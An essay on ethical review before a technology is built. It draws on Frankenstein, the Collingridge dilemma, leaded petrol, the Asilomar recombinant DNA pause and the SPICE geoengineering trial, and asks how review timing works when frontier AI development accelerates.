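# Ethical Review Before Creation, and Whether Some Technologies Should Never Be Built

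## The question, and what must hold for a review to change an outcome

Ethical review before creation examines a proposed technology's moral risks before anyone builds it, and the reviewers may advise on the project, change it or stop it. It is part of an older dispute between two kinds of advice that people worried about a powerful new technology tend to give. Some recommend deliberating early, through ethical review and stakeholder consultation (asking the people a technology would affect what they want, before the decision), so that the builders make a better thing. Others hold that nobody should build certain things, however carefully the builders deliberate.

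Responsible innovation, a school of research policy, calls for early deliberation and builds foresight, consultation and the ability to change course into a project from the start. Advice not to build more often draws on the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which serious possible harm can justify restraint before anyone has proven the harm. The two kinds of advice conflict most sharply over artificial agents, which are made things, including fictional creatures and AI systems, that pursue goals through their own actions. For AI systems, the argument is mostly about frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, and whether they may lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking. One possible route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same.

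Anyone deciding on a proposed agent needs to know which kind of advice fits the case, and anyone looking back on a review needs to know whether it could have changed the outcome.

### Victor Frankenstein's two decisions

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) contains both kinds of advice in one plot because its hero faces the decision twice. Victor Frankenstein, a student at Ingolstadt in Bavaria, discovers how to give life to dead matter. In the 1818 text, available from Project Gutenberg, he hesitates for a long time over whether to start with a being like himself or a simpler one, but never over whether to start at all. He works alone for nearly two years, neglects his letters home, and looks forward to the gratitude of a new species. Small parts slow him down, so he decides to make the creature about eight feet tall. On the night it comes to life, Victor runs from the room. When the creature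 comes to his bedside and stretches out a hand, he runs again, this time to the courtyard.

Victor faces the question again once the creature has learned to speak and reason. People have met the creature with horror, and he has killed Victor's brother. He now asks Victor to make him a companion as hideous as himself, and promises that the two of them will disappear into the wilds of South America. This time Victor considers the consequences first, and objects that the pair will come back looking for human sympathy and will meet hatred. He weighs the creature's early kindness against his threats, and after "a long pause of reflection" he agrees, on the creature's oath that both will leave Europe.

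On a remote Scottish island, with the companion half finished, Victor changes his mind. He knows nothing of her disposition, and she might turn out far worse than her mate. The creature has sworn to keep away from people but she has not, and she might refuse a bargain made before she existed. The two might loathe each other. They might also have children, and their descendants could threaten the whole human species. Then he looks up, sees the creature grinning at the window, and tears the body to pieces. The creature answers that he will be with Victor on his wedding night. He soon strangles Victor's friend Henry Clerval, and later strangles Victor's bride, Elizabeth, on the wedding night. Athenaeum Review points out that Victor had promised to tell her his secret the next day.

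Baylor College of Medicine's *Frankenstein at 200* (2018) attributes both disasters to Victor's isolation, since he worked alone each time, shut out anyone who might have offered an impartial view, and kept silent when he could have warned people. This explanation is hard to dispute for the making of the creature. It needs adjusting for the companion, because Victor did consider the consequences for strangers and future generations, but had no one to check his reasoning. He thought the creature's wedding-night threat was against his own life and resolved to die fighting, when the person in danger was Elizabeth. If he had told her about the threat, she might have read it differently.

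### Two mock reviews

An institutional review board, or IRB, is a committee that a university or other research body sets up to protect the people its researchers study. It can monitor a project and halt it. Gary Harrison, an English professor at the University of New Mexico, and William Gannon, a biologist and research-ethics compliance officer there, imagined what would have happened if Victor had had to face one. Their paper contains a full application in his name, based on the science of the day. *The Horror that Haunts Science* (Cohen, 2018) gives the application's date as 1 August 1790 and its title as "Electro-chemical Mechanisms of Animation". In it, Victor proposes to "reverse the processes of death" by collecting human anatomical specimens, putting them together and trying to restore life.

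He also promises that if he succeeds, he will tell the creature about the study and, if it is capable of choosing, let it choose whether to take part in further observation. If its capacity is diminished, he will bring in a third party to act in its interest. He also promises to treat "the being" according to recognised standards.

According to ScienceBlog's *Frankenstein and the Institutional Review Board*, Victor would have had to submit the rest of the usual paperwork: a scientific rationale, hypotheses, a study design, a timeline, and a plan for paying his participant and protecting his privacy. He would also have had to explain how the participant could withdraw, list anticipated and unanticipated problems, and describe the risks and benefits for his university, the community and science. American boards work from the Belmont Report, which followed the exposure of the Tuskegee study,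 in which government researchers left 399 men with syphilis untreated and uninformed, even after penicillin became available. The report rests on respect for persons, beneficence and justice, and Victor violates nearly all of it.

Harrison and Gannon think a board might have averted the tragedy, because the application would have required Victor to consider the consequences of his experiment and to acknowledge his responsibilities to the creature, "if not fulfill" them. A careful board would have asked who would look after the creature, and could also have asked why it had to be eight feet tall and what the townspeople should expect. But a written acknowledgement would not have been enough to bind Victor, who breaks a solemn promise to the creature in the novel. The board would also have needed a way to hold him to his word once he was back in his chamber.

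The application also shows what a board would be likely to miss. ScienceBlog describes it as dry, dispassionate and focused on the research goals, and says it tends to defer the moral problems that Shelley emphasizes. The clearest example is Victor's promise of choice, which gives the creature a say only over whether observation continues after he is brought to life. Nobody can ask him beforehand whether he wants to exist. Once alive, he can leave the study, but he will still be the only one of his kind and frightening to look at.

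In November 2019, a proposal from Victor went before another review board, at a three-day University of California, Santa Cruz conference for the novel's 200th anniversary. The board was a panel of senior researchers: Nandini Bhattacharya, George Blumenthal, Michael Chemers, David Haussler and Jenny Reardon. Their discussion went well beyond the protection of one research subject, to the Manhattan Project, CRISPR gene editing and the commission that produced the Belmont Report. For the atomic bomb, at least, no consent form or aftercare plan can settle whether anyone should build it.

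Everyone involved in the two exercises had read the book, which weakens both as evidence about reviews. Reviewers who know that the creature will kill are in a much better position than reviewers in 1790 would have been. Cohen notes that even a real Frankenstein would have faced no ethical review then. *Frankenstein; or, the modern Prometheus*, a teaching article that borrows the novel's full title, includes a related caution about judging the past by present moral standards. The mock reviews are better evidence of what an application leads a researcher to write down than of what a board would have foreseen.

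### Making the creature, or failing to care for him

Readers disagree about what Victor did wrong, and their disagreement closely matches the dispute over technology. The more popular reading is that he was wrong to make the creature. Cohen counted more than 250 scientific papers that mention Frankenstein, apart from the many references to Frankenfoods and Frankencells, and found that by far the largest share of this literature dwells on scientists who play God and bring punishment on everyone. The novel supports this reading when Victor tells his listener to learn from him "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge", and when he calls any study that weakens a man's affections unlawful. But some of this support was not in the first edition, since Shelley added passages of religious remorse for the 1831 edition, according to Hektoen International.

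The other reading is that Victor did wrong by abandoning the creature. Its best-known advocate, the French sociologist of science Bruno Latour (2012), argues in *Love Your Monsters* that horror at Victor's hubris has hidden this greater sin. Latour is writing about environmental politics, and he thinks greens respond to the unwanted effects of technology by concluding that people should abstain and repent. In his view, such effects are a normal part of any action, and people should stay and deal with them. He therefore wants to keep the precautionary principle but treat it as a duty to follow consequences "all the way" rather than as a rule of abstention. *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, a summary from his publisher, the Breakthrough Institute, gives the underlying premise that nobody can make a flawless technology, so the work of care never ends.

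The bioethicists Koplin and Massie reach a similar view in a passage on brain organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in the laboratory) and chimaeras, which appears in *Science, politics, ethics and the pandemic*. They hold that Victor's most serious moral error was ignoring his obligations to the creature, rather than pursuing the breakthrough, which might have saved lives. They also warn that existing regulations do not always anticipate the moral problems that new kinds of organism raise.

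Latour's version has drawn two objections. Physics World argues that a close reading of Shelley contradicts the parental interpretation. Nothing in the story suggests that the creature has an abnormal brain that needs guidance, and by his own account he became a fiend because human rejection made him miserable. If so, a devoted Victor might not have been enough, because strangers would still have recoiled. Hamilton, in *Love Your Scapegoats*, answers Latour by rewriting the plot. In Hamilton's version, the true maker is Victor's chemistry teacher, Professor Waldman, and Victor is an anxious assistant who flees and has a breakdown. Waldman stays and glories in what has happened, which suggests that a maker can stand by his creation and be proud of it without this reassuring the people around them.

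Neither reading covers the whole novel, and each is put forward by a character with something to gain from it. Victor blames knowledge, which draws attention away from his having run away, and the creature blames neglect, which helps excuse his having strangled people. The case for care is strong for the creature, because even Victor grants that the creature showed a promise of virtue at first. It is weaker for the companion, because resolving to be a better parent would not remove Victor's fear that her descendants would endanger humanity. Latour's advice to follow consequences through also assumes, though he does not discuss it, that the maker will still be around and able to act after the first thing goes wrong. That is a fair assumption for most technologies. But if nobody could reverse a creation's first failure, care afterwards would come too late, and we would again have to ask whether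 to make it.

### Objections to how, and objections to whether

Some objections are to how a technology is built, and a different version or way of making it would satisfy the objector. Others are to building it at all, because the objector minds that the thing will exist or that anyone will be able to make it. Reviewers can tell the two apart by asking the objector which change would be enough. If the objector names one, the review can work with it. If no change would be enough, the review can stop the project or overrule the objection, but it cannot resolve the objection by improving the design.

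Victor's worries about the companion show that it can be hard to tell an objection to how something is made from an objection to whether it should be made. The worry that sounds most absolute, that she would bear a race of descendants, is about how, because he could have tried to make her unable to bear children. He might also have addressed her unknown disposition by making a simpler being first and allowing a long period of observation. No redesign, however, would let her agree to exile before she exists. Anyone who thinks it wrong to create a person for someone else's use, on terms she never accepted, is objecting to whether she should be made at all. Harm to the created being can support either kind of objection, depending on whether better treatment would remove the harm.

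Some objections could be met in principle, but nobody yet knows how. These call for a moratorium, which is a halt for a set time or until stated conditions are met. An objection to building a technology at all calls for relinquishment, which means giving up that line of technology for good. The two can look identical for years because nobody is building in either case, and people who want the technology built eventually may sign the same demand for a halt as people who want it never built.

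The distinction matters for anyone running a review because boards are good at setting conditions, so they are always tempted to turn an objection to doing a project at all into a list of objections to how it would be done. Victor does this himself in Harrison and Gannon's imaginary application, where he turns the question of whether to make a solitary being of a new kind into a matter of information sheets, a right to withdraw and an independent representative. Each of these improves the project, but none gives someone who thinks Victor should leave the dead alone any more reason to approve it.

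### What a review can do to a project

The effect of a review is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. There are five possibilities:

- No effect. The builder does what he would have done anyway. This includes the builder who rewrites his application and leaves his experiment as it was, and also the one who runs out of money the week after the board turns him down.
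- Delay. The builder makes the same thing later. A board can bring this about with a stage gate, a point at which a project may continue only if it meets stated conditions.
- Altered design. Victor makes a smaller being, or a simpler one, or arranges for someone to be in the room when it wakes.
- Abandonment. This builder gives the project up.
- Displacement. This builder stops, and another builds much the same thing.

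Unlike the rest, displacement happens where the board cannot see it. The board will record an abandoned project, which looks like the strongest result a review can have, while another builder supplies the same technology, possibly later and possibly with less care. Altered designs can also be displaced if customers or funders prefer a competitor's unaltered one. But a safer design can also spread because other builders can copy it, whereas a builder who withdraws leaves only an example to follow.

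### Three conditions, multiplied

For a review to prevent a particular harm by the route its supporters have in mind, three things have to happen. The review has to foresee the problem. The builder's decision has to change as a result. And no other builder may undo the change. Call these foresight (F), decision (D) and holding (H). The probability that all three happen is

P(F and D and H) = P(F) × P(D given F) × P(H given F and D).

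The factors are conditional, so the formula does not assume independence. P(D given F) is the chance that the decision changes when reviewers have seen the problem. This may be much higher or lower than the chance that builders change their minds in general.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a review has a 0.6 chance of foreseeing the problem, a warning has a 0.5 chance of changing the decision, and a changed decision has a 0.4 chance of holding. The chance of preventing the harm is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. Of a hundred projects that would otherwise cause serious harm, the reviewers would foresee the problem in sixty, change the decision in thirty and prevent the harm in twelve.

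| Illustrative case | Foresight | Decision | Holding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| A panel that misses nothing | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Holding doubled | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Perfect panel, obedient builder, eager rivals | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, but some factors are already too high to double. Foresight is at 0.6, so even a flawless panel would raise the result only to 0.20. Holding is at 0.4, and doubling it would give 0.24. In the last row, the reviewers make no mistakes and the builder does everything they ask, but the result is still 0.02 because somebody else almost always builds the technology anyway. A better ethics panel cannot make up for a factor near zero. Effort usually helps most when it goes toward the smallest factor, provided that anyone knows how to raise it.

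Estimating the factors is much harder than multiplying them. Foresight is limited by the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, and hard to change later, when they are known. The factors also affect one another. A panel that publishes a convincing reason for stopping may persuade rival builders too, which raises holding, while a warning that reveals the technology is feasible may lower it. The product also omits some of a review's value. A delay can give other people time to prepare, and a review can change a project for the wrong reason and, by luck, avert a harm that nobody had foreseen.

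It also leaves out the benefits lost when a review stops a project. The geneticist J. Craig Venter, who has been called a Frankenstein for trying to make artificial bacteria, told Cohen that people who spread fear of such work may do more damage to humanity than the things they fear. Venter has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, Victor's stated aim was to banish disease, and a board that stopped him would have had to weigh that aim against the danger. A review that stops every project would be a poor one, even though it would score well on foresight and decision.

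The chain leads to different results for Victor's two projects. A board hearing his first application might well have foreseen that the creature would need looking after. Decision is the weak factor, because Victor describes being driven by an almost frantic impulse, and he was working in secret, so a committee could hardly have inspected the room at the top of the house. A decision to stop him would almost certainly have held, since Victor believed that he alone had found the secret, and he refuses to pass it on even to the man who hears his story. The creature, at the end, plans to burn his own body so that his remains will give no help to anyone who "would create such another". Builders of real technologies are seldom the only people able to build them, and even Victor needed the discoveries of an English philosopher before he could begin on the companion.

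Victor reviewed his own plan to make the companion, and every condition held: he foresaw a danger to the human species, he changed his decision, and nobody else took up the work. The race he feared never came into being. Clerval and Elizabeth still died, because he had examined the consequences of finishing the companion far more closely than those of breaking his promise to the creature, who was already alive, angry and watching through the window.

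## Deciding when to hold the review

Victor thought of his most serious objections to the companion only after he had promised to make her, by which time backing out was dangerous. He should have thought harder before promising, but he might not have seen every problem until he started the work.

This is the Collingridge dilemma on a small scale. David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher, called it the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To illustrate how little people can foresee early on, he describes a British Royal Commission that studied the motor car in the early 1900s and thought its most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Their view was reasonable, since dust was a real nuisance and nobody they could have consulted had ever lived in a city built around cars.

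### How lead stayed in petrol

Collingridge uses lead in petrol to explain why later change becomes "expensive, difficult and time consuming". In the 1920s, American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to prevent knock, a kind of uneven burning that wastes power and damages engines. Car makers could then design engines that compressed the fuel harder and got more work out of it, and refiners built their plants to supply petrol for those engines. By the 1970s, when governments began to act on evidence that lead could harm children's brains, removing it meant changing the engines, the refineries or both. Collingridge calls this process entrenchment, in which other technologies adjust to the first one until it can't be removed without altering them too.

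The lead additive in petrol had gone through an early review. After several workers making it died, the US Surgeon General called a conference in 1925, and the producer suspended sales while an expert committee examined drivers and garage workers. The committee reported in 1926 that it had found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use might create hazards it had been unable to study, and asked for research to continue. Sales resumed without any plan for withdrawing the additive if such hazards appeared. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, according to the United Nations Environment Programme.

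### Preferring choices that are cheap to correct

Much of Collingridge's book is about his remedy for the dilemma, which people often leave out when they quote it. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, because people choosing a new technology usually act in ignorance, unable even to list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He advised them to assume that they may be mistaken, and to prefer options whose mistakes they would discover quickly and could correct easily. They should also keep alternatives available so that they can switch. For lead, this might have meant keeping another way of preventing knock in commercial use, such as blending petrol with alcohol, and designing engines that could run on either fuel.

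This takes little foresight, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one design brings benefits worth 10 and would cost 60 to undo, while a more flexible design brings benefits worth 7 and would cost 5 to undo. Choosing the flexible design gives up 3 for certain and saves 55 if the design later has to be undone. If p is the chance of that happening, the flexible design is better whenever 55p is greater than 3. The builders therefore only have to judge whether p is above about 5.5 per cent.

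A company that follows this remedy by keeping two systems going pays for both, and may lose the market to a cheaper rival that commits everything to one of them. Collingridge himself counted competition among the causes of inflexibility. His remedy also requires that people can detect the mistake and survive it. For an artificial agent, that may depend on the single decision of whether to publish the model for anyone to download. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot get back copies that others have downloaded.

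The timing of a review should depend more on what the builder is about to do than on the date. The review should come before any step that would be hard to undo, and a project may have several. Publishing a model is one such step, and Victor Frankenstein's promise to make his creature a companion was another. A stage gate can enforce this timing if someone places it before the right step.

### Trying to see ahead anyway

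Some philosophers think that early reviewers can do better than Collingridge allowed. Their approach, anticipatory ethics, is to identify a technology's moral problems before it spreads, while its designers can still act on the findings. Philip Brey, a Dutch philosopher of technology, set out one method in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012). He distinguishes three levels: the technology in general, the particular products people make with it, and the ways people use those products. Reviewers can study the first level earliest. With AI agents, for example, they can ask at the outset what follows from letting any software act for a person without step-by-step supervision. They need a prototype to test how a particular agent behaves, and they need users to measure how it affects the users' work. By matching their methods to the stage of development, reviewers can address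 some moral questions early and leave others until they have the evidence to answer them.

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt, had already attacked much of this kind of work in *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* (2007). He objected to a form of argument common in writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement. The writer begins with an "if", such as people one day being able to connect their brains to machines or live for centuries, and moves to a "then", a consequence that society must urgently address. In between, the writer starts treating a possible technology as one that is on its way. Nordmann thought moral attention was scarce and that this argument wasted it on incredible futures while real problems went without it.

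Rebecca Roache, a British philosopher, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that avoiding speculation would leave science without moral guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She argues that ethicists should focus on issues where their attention can do the most good, whether or not those issues are current or likely. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants ethicists to discuss only what already exists, but reviewers still need some judgement of probability. Without it, they would always give priority to the worst future anyone can imagine.

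Another reply is that reviewers can still consider hypothetical technologies if they claim less about the consequences. They can suppose a plausible extension of today's AI systems and ask what hazards it would create in roughly today's economy and under today's laws, without predicting how the world will turn out. For instance, if agents could reliably shop, book and negotiate for people, the large companies that already run the main online platforms could gain more power over their users. That claim can be true even if such agents never arrive, and it gives designers and regulators something to work on in advance. On this view, reviewers can usefully anticipate hazards only while both the technology and the society around it still resemble those they know.

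Anticipation is most worthwhile when a technology is improving fast, could reach the public soon after a discovery, and might turn out very well or very badly, and when its designers can still change it. AI arguably meets all four conditions, although people dispute the second, because companies often take years to reorganise their work around a new tool. Defenders of anticipation say that researchers' warnings about discrimination by machine-learning systems used to make decisions about people kept the damage smaller than it would have been. This is hard to verify, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings. Some of the best-known work also examined products already on sale. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial face-analysis software and found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and under 1 per cent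 for lighter-skinned men. This is closer to Collingridge's remedy of catching a mistake while it is still easy to fix than to foreseeing it.

AI that transformed most of society at once would be much harder to anticipate, because reviewers could no longer assume that the rest of the world would stay the same. Optimists reply that if such systems come within a decade or so, they will probably descend from present ones, and that the companies likely to build them already exist and can be influenced. Reviewers can at least examine those companies' stated aims. They can already ask a company that intends to build superintelligence how the public would keep control over it, and it would be useful to learn that the company has no answer. But if the systems work on quite different principles, or arrive in a very different world, much of the detailed preparation will be wasted.

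### The recombinant DNA pause

The best-known attempt to review a technology early began in 1971, when Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to object to an experiment Berg was planning. Berg wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack objected that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a much easier way to join pieces of DNA and copy them in bacteria, so many more laboratories would soon be able to do similar experiments.

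In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it. The other would join DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution with a third kind, which used animal DNA more generally. They also called for an international meeting and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to consider drawing up guidelines. The letter had no legal force, but researchers appear to have followed it.

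The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 140 people came, mostly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. The biologists disagreed about how dangerous the work was, and some wanted no rules at all. One evening the lawyers explained the legal consequences a scientist might face if their organism made somebody ill, which seems to have made the biologists take the risks more seriously. By the end, nearly everyone supported letting most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier.

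The precautions were physical and biological. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory, which would protect people even if a researcher was careless. The participants also agreed that nobody should yet do certain experiments, including any that copied genes from highly dangerous microbes. In June 1976 the NIH turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines, with four levels of physical containment, and made compliance a condition of its grants.

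The NIH began relaxing the rules around 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Specialists in infectious disease doubted that anyone could accidentally turn the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. In 1979 NIH scientists reported a direct test of the original fear. They put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and found that the DNA was far less able to infect mice in this form than as part of the virus itself.

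It is hard to say what the pause changed. It delayed the listed experiments by about seven months, and the containment rules held up some of them for several years more. It also led laboratories to adopt the weakened strains, but nobody abandoned the technology. Later evidence suggests that most of the experiments posed little danger, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the restrictions needless. But he was relying on results that nobody had in 1974. The early rules were strict and easy to loosen, so the biologists could correct their mistake without losing much once they had better information. If they had started with no rules and the experiments had proved dangerous, the mistake might have been much harder to correct.

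Berg doubted that others could easily repeat it. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, he wrote that most of the scientists involved in the 1970s worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors had commercial interests to protect. Conditions in 1974 support much of his argument. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and most depended on public funders who could enforce the rules afterwards. But there were already some commercial interests. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer, another of the signatories, helped to found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

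The request was also easy to accept. It covered a few experiments, a meeting was planned, and the people most exposed to an accident were the researchers and their own staff. Any of these may have mattered as much as the shortage of commercial interests, and one episode isn't enough to separate their effects. It does suggest that a voluntary pause has its best chance before companies have customers and investors waiting for the product, although reviewers also know less about the product at that stage.

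Others have objected to who took part. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, even though the matter went well beyond their technical competence. The organisers had largely confined the discussion to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, argued in 2015 that people had drawn a bad lesson from Asilomar, namely that scientists should decide which problems a technology raises and the public should wait to hear from them.

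The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, held at the same site in February 2025, addressed some of these criticisms. They put biological weapons on the programme and invited people from well outside molecular biology. They also included a theme on biotechnologies "beyond conventional containment", such as organisms intended for release. This was a serious reassessment of the 1975 rules, which assumed that the organisms should stay in the laboratory. Secure laboratories and weakened bacteria are little help when the product has to survive in a field, so a review that copied the 1975 rules would fail for such products even if it were perfectly timed.

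### When development outpaces the review

About seven months passed between Berg's letter and Asilomar, and the biologists were still discussing much the same experiments when they met. Reviewers of frontier AI may not have that advantage. The closest outside look at the pace of development inside an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR's researchers access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October.

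The researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research itself. That is a partial form of recursive self-improvement, with people still directing the work.

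The estimate may be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports these caveats and gives METR's own plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR regarded this as very weak evidence. Outsiders cannot check much of the rest, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also judged that a risk report Anthropic had published in August "overall understates the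 level of acceleration". A reviewer relying on the company's public account would therefore have had too low a figure.

METR's assessment was itself a kind of review, and it took 11 weeks. At 1.9 times its old rate, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 21 weeks. Going by the dates in The Indian Express, it also finished training two more unreleased models at around the same time. By the time a panel is ready to report on one model, the developer may therefore already be using its successor.

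Speed can also close the gap in which a review is useful at all. Let K be the time when a technology's effects become clear, E the time when changing it becomes too expensive, and R the length of the review. A review that waits for evidence of the effects can help only if

K + R ≤ E.

Suppose a technology's effects become clear after 24 months, changing it becomes too expensive after 36, and the review takes 9. The reviewers finish in month 33, with three months to spare. Now suppose everything except the review happens twice as fast. The effects are clear after 12 months and the reviewers finish in month 21, three months after change became too expensive. The problem may be worse than that, because some effects, such as those on employment or children's development, still take as long to appear. If the effects still become clear only after 24 months, but change becomes too expensive after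 18, the technology is entrenched six months before its effects are known.

METR's estimate does not show that this has happened, because it concerns how quickly one company's models improve, and E depends more on how quickly people come to rely on them. A business that buys a better model every few months may still be able to do without it.

Speed is also the basis of an objection to responsible innovation. *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), a briefing from the ASU Future of Being Human initiative, argues that the field's methods assume "time to think". Consultation and collective deliberation take months and depend on people sharing what they know. If capabilities jump every month and companies keep the important results secret, ethics boards and public meetings will be discussing a system that is already out of date. An OpenAI research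 tool prepared this briefing and its companion, *Responsible Innovation and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and Andrew Maynard, who directs the initiative at Arizona State University, edited both. Neither is therefore much of an authority, but the reasoning is simple enough to judge on its own.

This is a strong objection to holding one long review of each model, but a weaker one to preparing in advance. Reviewers can shorten R by deciding beforehand which test results would call for which response, so that they need only run the tests when a new model arrives. Early access to unreleased models would bring K forward for any effect that shows up in testing, and following Collingridge's advice to keep alternatives in use would delay E. None of this helps much with a danger that nobody thought to test for, because people still need time to notice and understand it.

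The developer can also slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend). WPXI reports that he called six weeks substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay covers only that stage of the work. If progress were twice as fast as before, a company that stopped improving its models altogether for six weeks would give up about twelve weeks of progress at the old pace, but its reviewers would still have only six weeks to think.

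## Building the review into the project: responsible innovation

Responsible innovation tries to avoid the delay of a separate outside review by making the review part of the research itself.

### The four dimensions

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, three researchers at British universities, set out the best-known version of responsible innovation in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013). They describe it as "taking care of the future", and they began with the questions people ask when they hear about a new technology. Many of these are about the purpose of the work and who stands to gain, which an ordinary risk assessment leaves out. The framework has four dimensions. To illustrate them, suppose a team is building an AI agent that negotiates rents for landlords.

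- **Anticipation** means working through what might happen, including effects that nobody intends. The team might ask what would happen to rents if every landlord in a city used the same agent.
- **Inclusion** means involving people other than the builders and their customers, which here would mean tenants.
- **Reflexivity** means examining one's own assumptions and commitments. The team may be measuring success by landlords' income simply because landlords are paying for the software.
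- **Responsiveness** means changing course when the team learns something that calls for it. The team might stop its agents from sharing data about rents, or drop the product.

Anticipation, inclusion and reflexivity should all improve a review's foresight, and responsiveness should make the builder more likely to change a decision after a warning. None of the four stops a rival from selling landlords the agent that this team gave up. A funder can partly address this by setting the same requirements for everyone it funds.

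The European Union tried this on a large scale. In 2011 René von Schomberg, a philosopher and European Commission official, defined responsible innovation as a transparent process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another, so that research and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. His definition is the usual one in Europe. The Commission announced the same year that it would reorganise European research around the idea under Horizon 2020, its funding programme for 2014 to 2020, according to *Responsible Innovation*, a case study for the REF, the British assessment of university research. In practice, officials divided the idea into topics such as public engagement, open access, gender equality and science education. These are worthwhile, but researchers could do well on all of them without asking whether their product would do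 harm. Robbins (2025), in *The New Innovators’ Dilemma*, writes that the principle carried over into the next programme, Horizon Europe, although the part of Horizon 2020 that paid specifically for such work had no direct successor.

### The SPICE balloon

The best-known trial of the framework involved Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), a British project that began in October 2010. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet by throwing up particles that reflect sunlight. SPICE was meant to find out whether people could do the same deliberately, a form of geoengineering. Most of its £1.6 million came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder.

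Nearly all the work took place in laboratories and on computers. The exception was an outdoor test in which a helium balloon would lift a hose one kilometre above a field in Norfolk, and the hose would spray out about 150 litres of water, or two bathfuls. The engineers wanted to see how the balloon and hose moved in the wind so they could check the computer models they were using to design a version 20 kilometres high.

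In *Experiment Earth*, his account of three years studying the project, Stilgoe reports that two university ethics committees approved the test. One replied that it met the standards because it involved no animals or human subjects. But the researchers described it as the first field test of a geoengineering technology in the UK, and environmental groups worried more about the test succeeding than about it going wrong.

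EPSRC had by then decided to hold back the money for the balloon. Parkhill and Pidgeon, who ran a public consultation on the project, write that EPSRC did so on the advice of peer reviewers and made the money depend on the project passing a stage gate. Companies often use stage gates to check that a new product works and will sell, but EPSRC used this one to apply the ideas of responsible innovation. Macnaghten chaired the stage-gate panel. His slides for the US National Academies, *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* (Macnaghten, 2023), list its members as an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from civil society and two social scientists.

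The panel met on 15 June 2011 and judged the test against five criteria.

| What the team had to show | Result | Further work required |
|---|---|---|
| The test was safe | Passed | None |
| It complied with the relevant regulations | Passed | None |
| The team could explain clearly what the test was and what it was for | Passed pending | A communications plan, a commitment to two-way discussion, and answers to awkward questions |
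| The team had described possible uses and effects, and would review them as evidence came in | Passed pending | The questions to settle before going ahead, and a review of what others had written on the risks and ethics |
| The team had ways to find out what the public and interested groups thought | Passed pending | Identifying those groups, talking to them, and making sure they knew about the test |

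On 7 September Macnaghten advised EPSRC to postpone the test until the team had done this extra work. A week later, with EPSRC's encouragement, the team announced the test at the British Science Festival, and newspapers wrote about an artificial volcano. On 23 September the researchers told EPSRC that somebody had applied for a patent on related technology and that campaign groups would probably send a letter of objection. EPSRC met them the same day and decided to postpone the test. The team cancelled it in spring 2012.

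Stilgoe writes that the research councils decided on the postponement before the campaigners' letter arrived, correcting a report in *Nature* that it was a response to the campaigners. But the councils already knew the letter was probably coming, so the campaigners may still have had some influence.

### The panel or the patent?

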